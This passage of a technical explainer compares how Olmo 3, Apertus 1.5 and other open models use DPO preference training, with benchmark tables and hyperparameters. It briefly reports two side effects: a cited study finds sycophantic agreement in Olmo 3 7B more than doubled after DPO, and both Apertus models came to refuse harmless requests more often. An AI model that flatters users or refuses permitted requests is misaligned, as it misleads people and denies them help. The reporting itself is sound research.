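The judged pairs caused trouble at first. Ai2 replaced the models and the judge behind OLMo 2's preference data with stronger ones, and the results did not improve. The developers concluded that nearly all the new responses were good, which left too little contrast within each pair. They then made the rejected responses worse on purpose. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for a 7B Instruct model in development:

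| Preference pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| New pairs from stronger models and a stronger judge | 55.4 |
| With responses from weak models added | 56.3 |
| With the worst response always rejected as well | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 pairs only | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 |

Ai2 takes the last row as a sign that the model learns different things from the two kinds of pair. About two thirds of the gain over the Qwen3 pairs alone came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On most of the other benchmarks, the combination raised the score by less than a point or lowered it slightly.

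In Ai2's experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while scores on AIME 2024 were still rising. Ai2 therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate.

The chosen responses were also much longer than the rejected ones, by more than roughly 550 tokens in a fifth of the pairs. For chat and multi-turn prompts, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This lowered the model's mathematics scores after DPO but improved its performance after reinforcement learning. The developers suggest that a concise 7B model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response during reinforcement learning.

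Because Ai2 released the data and the checkpoint from each stage, other researchers can look for effects that its benchmarks missed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often Olmo 3 7B wrongly agrees with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less of this behaviour than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone. Ai2's stage-by-stage tables have no separate score for sycophancy, so they show only the improvements.

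### Apertus 1.5: DPO after reinforcement learning

Apertus 1.5 is a fully open model family from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers ran reinforcement learning straight after SFT and then used DPO, rather than running DPO first. The 70-billion-parameter model had an offline DPO stage followed by an online one, while the 8-billion-parameter model had only the online stage.

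For the offline stage, the developers took prompts from Ai2's Instruct preference data and discarded the existing responses. They had 24 models, from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, respond to each prompt, and a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. This gave 245,898 pairs, with average scores of 4.90 for the chosen responses and 1.13 for the rejected ones. The model that did the scoring had also written 21.6% of the chosen responses, and the developers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own responses.

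In the online stage, the policy wrote several answers to each prompt, and a smaller judge scored them for helpfulness only. Each prompt again contributed its best and worst answers:

| | Offline, 70B | Online, 8B | Online, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning | After offline DPO |
| Beta | 25, length-normalised | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
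| Pairs per batch | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Answers per prompt | 24, from other models | 12, from the policy | 8, from the policy |

Each online run took less than 12 hours, but the 70B run needed 144 computing nodes, 16 of them for the judge.

Reinforcement learning raised the 8B model's average on the development benchmarks from 47.3 to 49.3, and DPO then raised it to 54.8. The 70B model's average rose from 52.2 after SFT to 55.3 after reinforcement learning and 61.2 after DPO. On six benchmarks that the developers never used to make decisions, DPO produced smaller gains of 2.4 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B. Some of the larger gain on the development benchmarks may come from tuning the recipe to them. The six benchmarks also include no tests of chat or tool use, where both models made large gains.

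The 70B model's AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4, and its average answer on chat benchmarks grew from 253 tokens to 495. The developers wanted longer answers because reinforcement learning had made them too short. Both models also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Why the smaller Apertus model skipped the offline stage

Xu, Turki and colleagues chose the recipe for the 8B model after comparing four ways of using DPO, starting from an intermediate SFT checkpoint:

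| Training after SFT | Development benchmarks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Offline and online pairs in each batch | 55.5 | 53.8 |

The combinations did best in this comparison, but when the developers repeated it on the final SFT checkpoints, online DPO alone matched the mixed batches. They therefore dropped the offline data to keep the pipeline simple. On the 70B model, however, online DPO alone led to short, brittle answers, so they used an offline stage to correct this. In a test with the previous generation's 70B model, the average answer shrank from 280 tokens to 160.

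The developers also compared losses, using the previous generation's 8B model. The best of 60 combinations of settings for standard DPO raised the average score by 4.1 points over SFT, and the top ten were within half a point of one another. The best combination for the length-normalised loss gained 5.5 points, but six of the first 16 did not improve on SFT. A higher $\beta$ made higher learning rates safe, and at $10^{-6}$ only a $\beta$ of 25 beat the SFT model. Anyone who copies the learning rate from this recipe without its $\beta$ could end up with a worse model than they started with.

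### Where other developers put the stage, and who leaves it out

Recent developers disagree about whether DPO should come before or after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Released | Place of the preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | After SFT, with no reinforcement learning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Before reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |
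| Ministral 3, reasoning models | December 2025 | After reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 | October 2026 | After reinforcement learning |

SmolLM3's developers independently used the same pairing as Ai2, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on what Lambert calls semi-online data. For Nemotron 3, released in December 2025, NVIDIA ran one offline stage combining DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad.

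Mistral AI finishes training its reasoning models with online DPO to improve conversation and instruction following. *Ministral 3* (2026) explains that the developers remove the model's reasoning before a reward model scores the answer, so the preference signal depends only on what the user will read. Ai2 instead used DPO to improve the reasoning itself, which may be why it ran DPO earlier in training.

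Many open reasoning models have no preference stage. OpenThoughts3 and s1, for example, used only SFT. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2 attributes the omission to a common view that preference training is for matching human values, not for making models more capable.

Lambert also suggests that DPO seldom comes up at the leading laboratories because most of them have enough engineers to run methods with higher peak performance, while DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. DPO may also help most in recipes like Olmo's, which train on text from many different teacher models, and less in cleaner ones. Lambert knows such recipes well from working on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but presents these ideas as hypotheses, which outsiders cannot test without the laboratories' own results.
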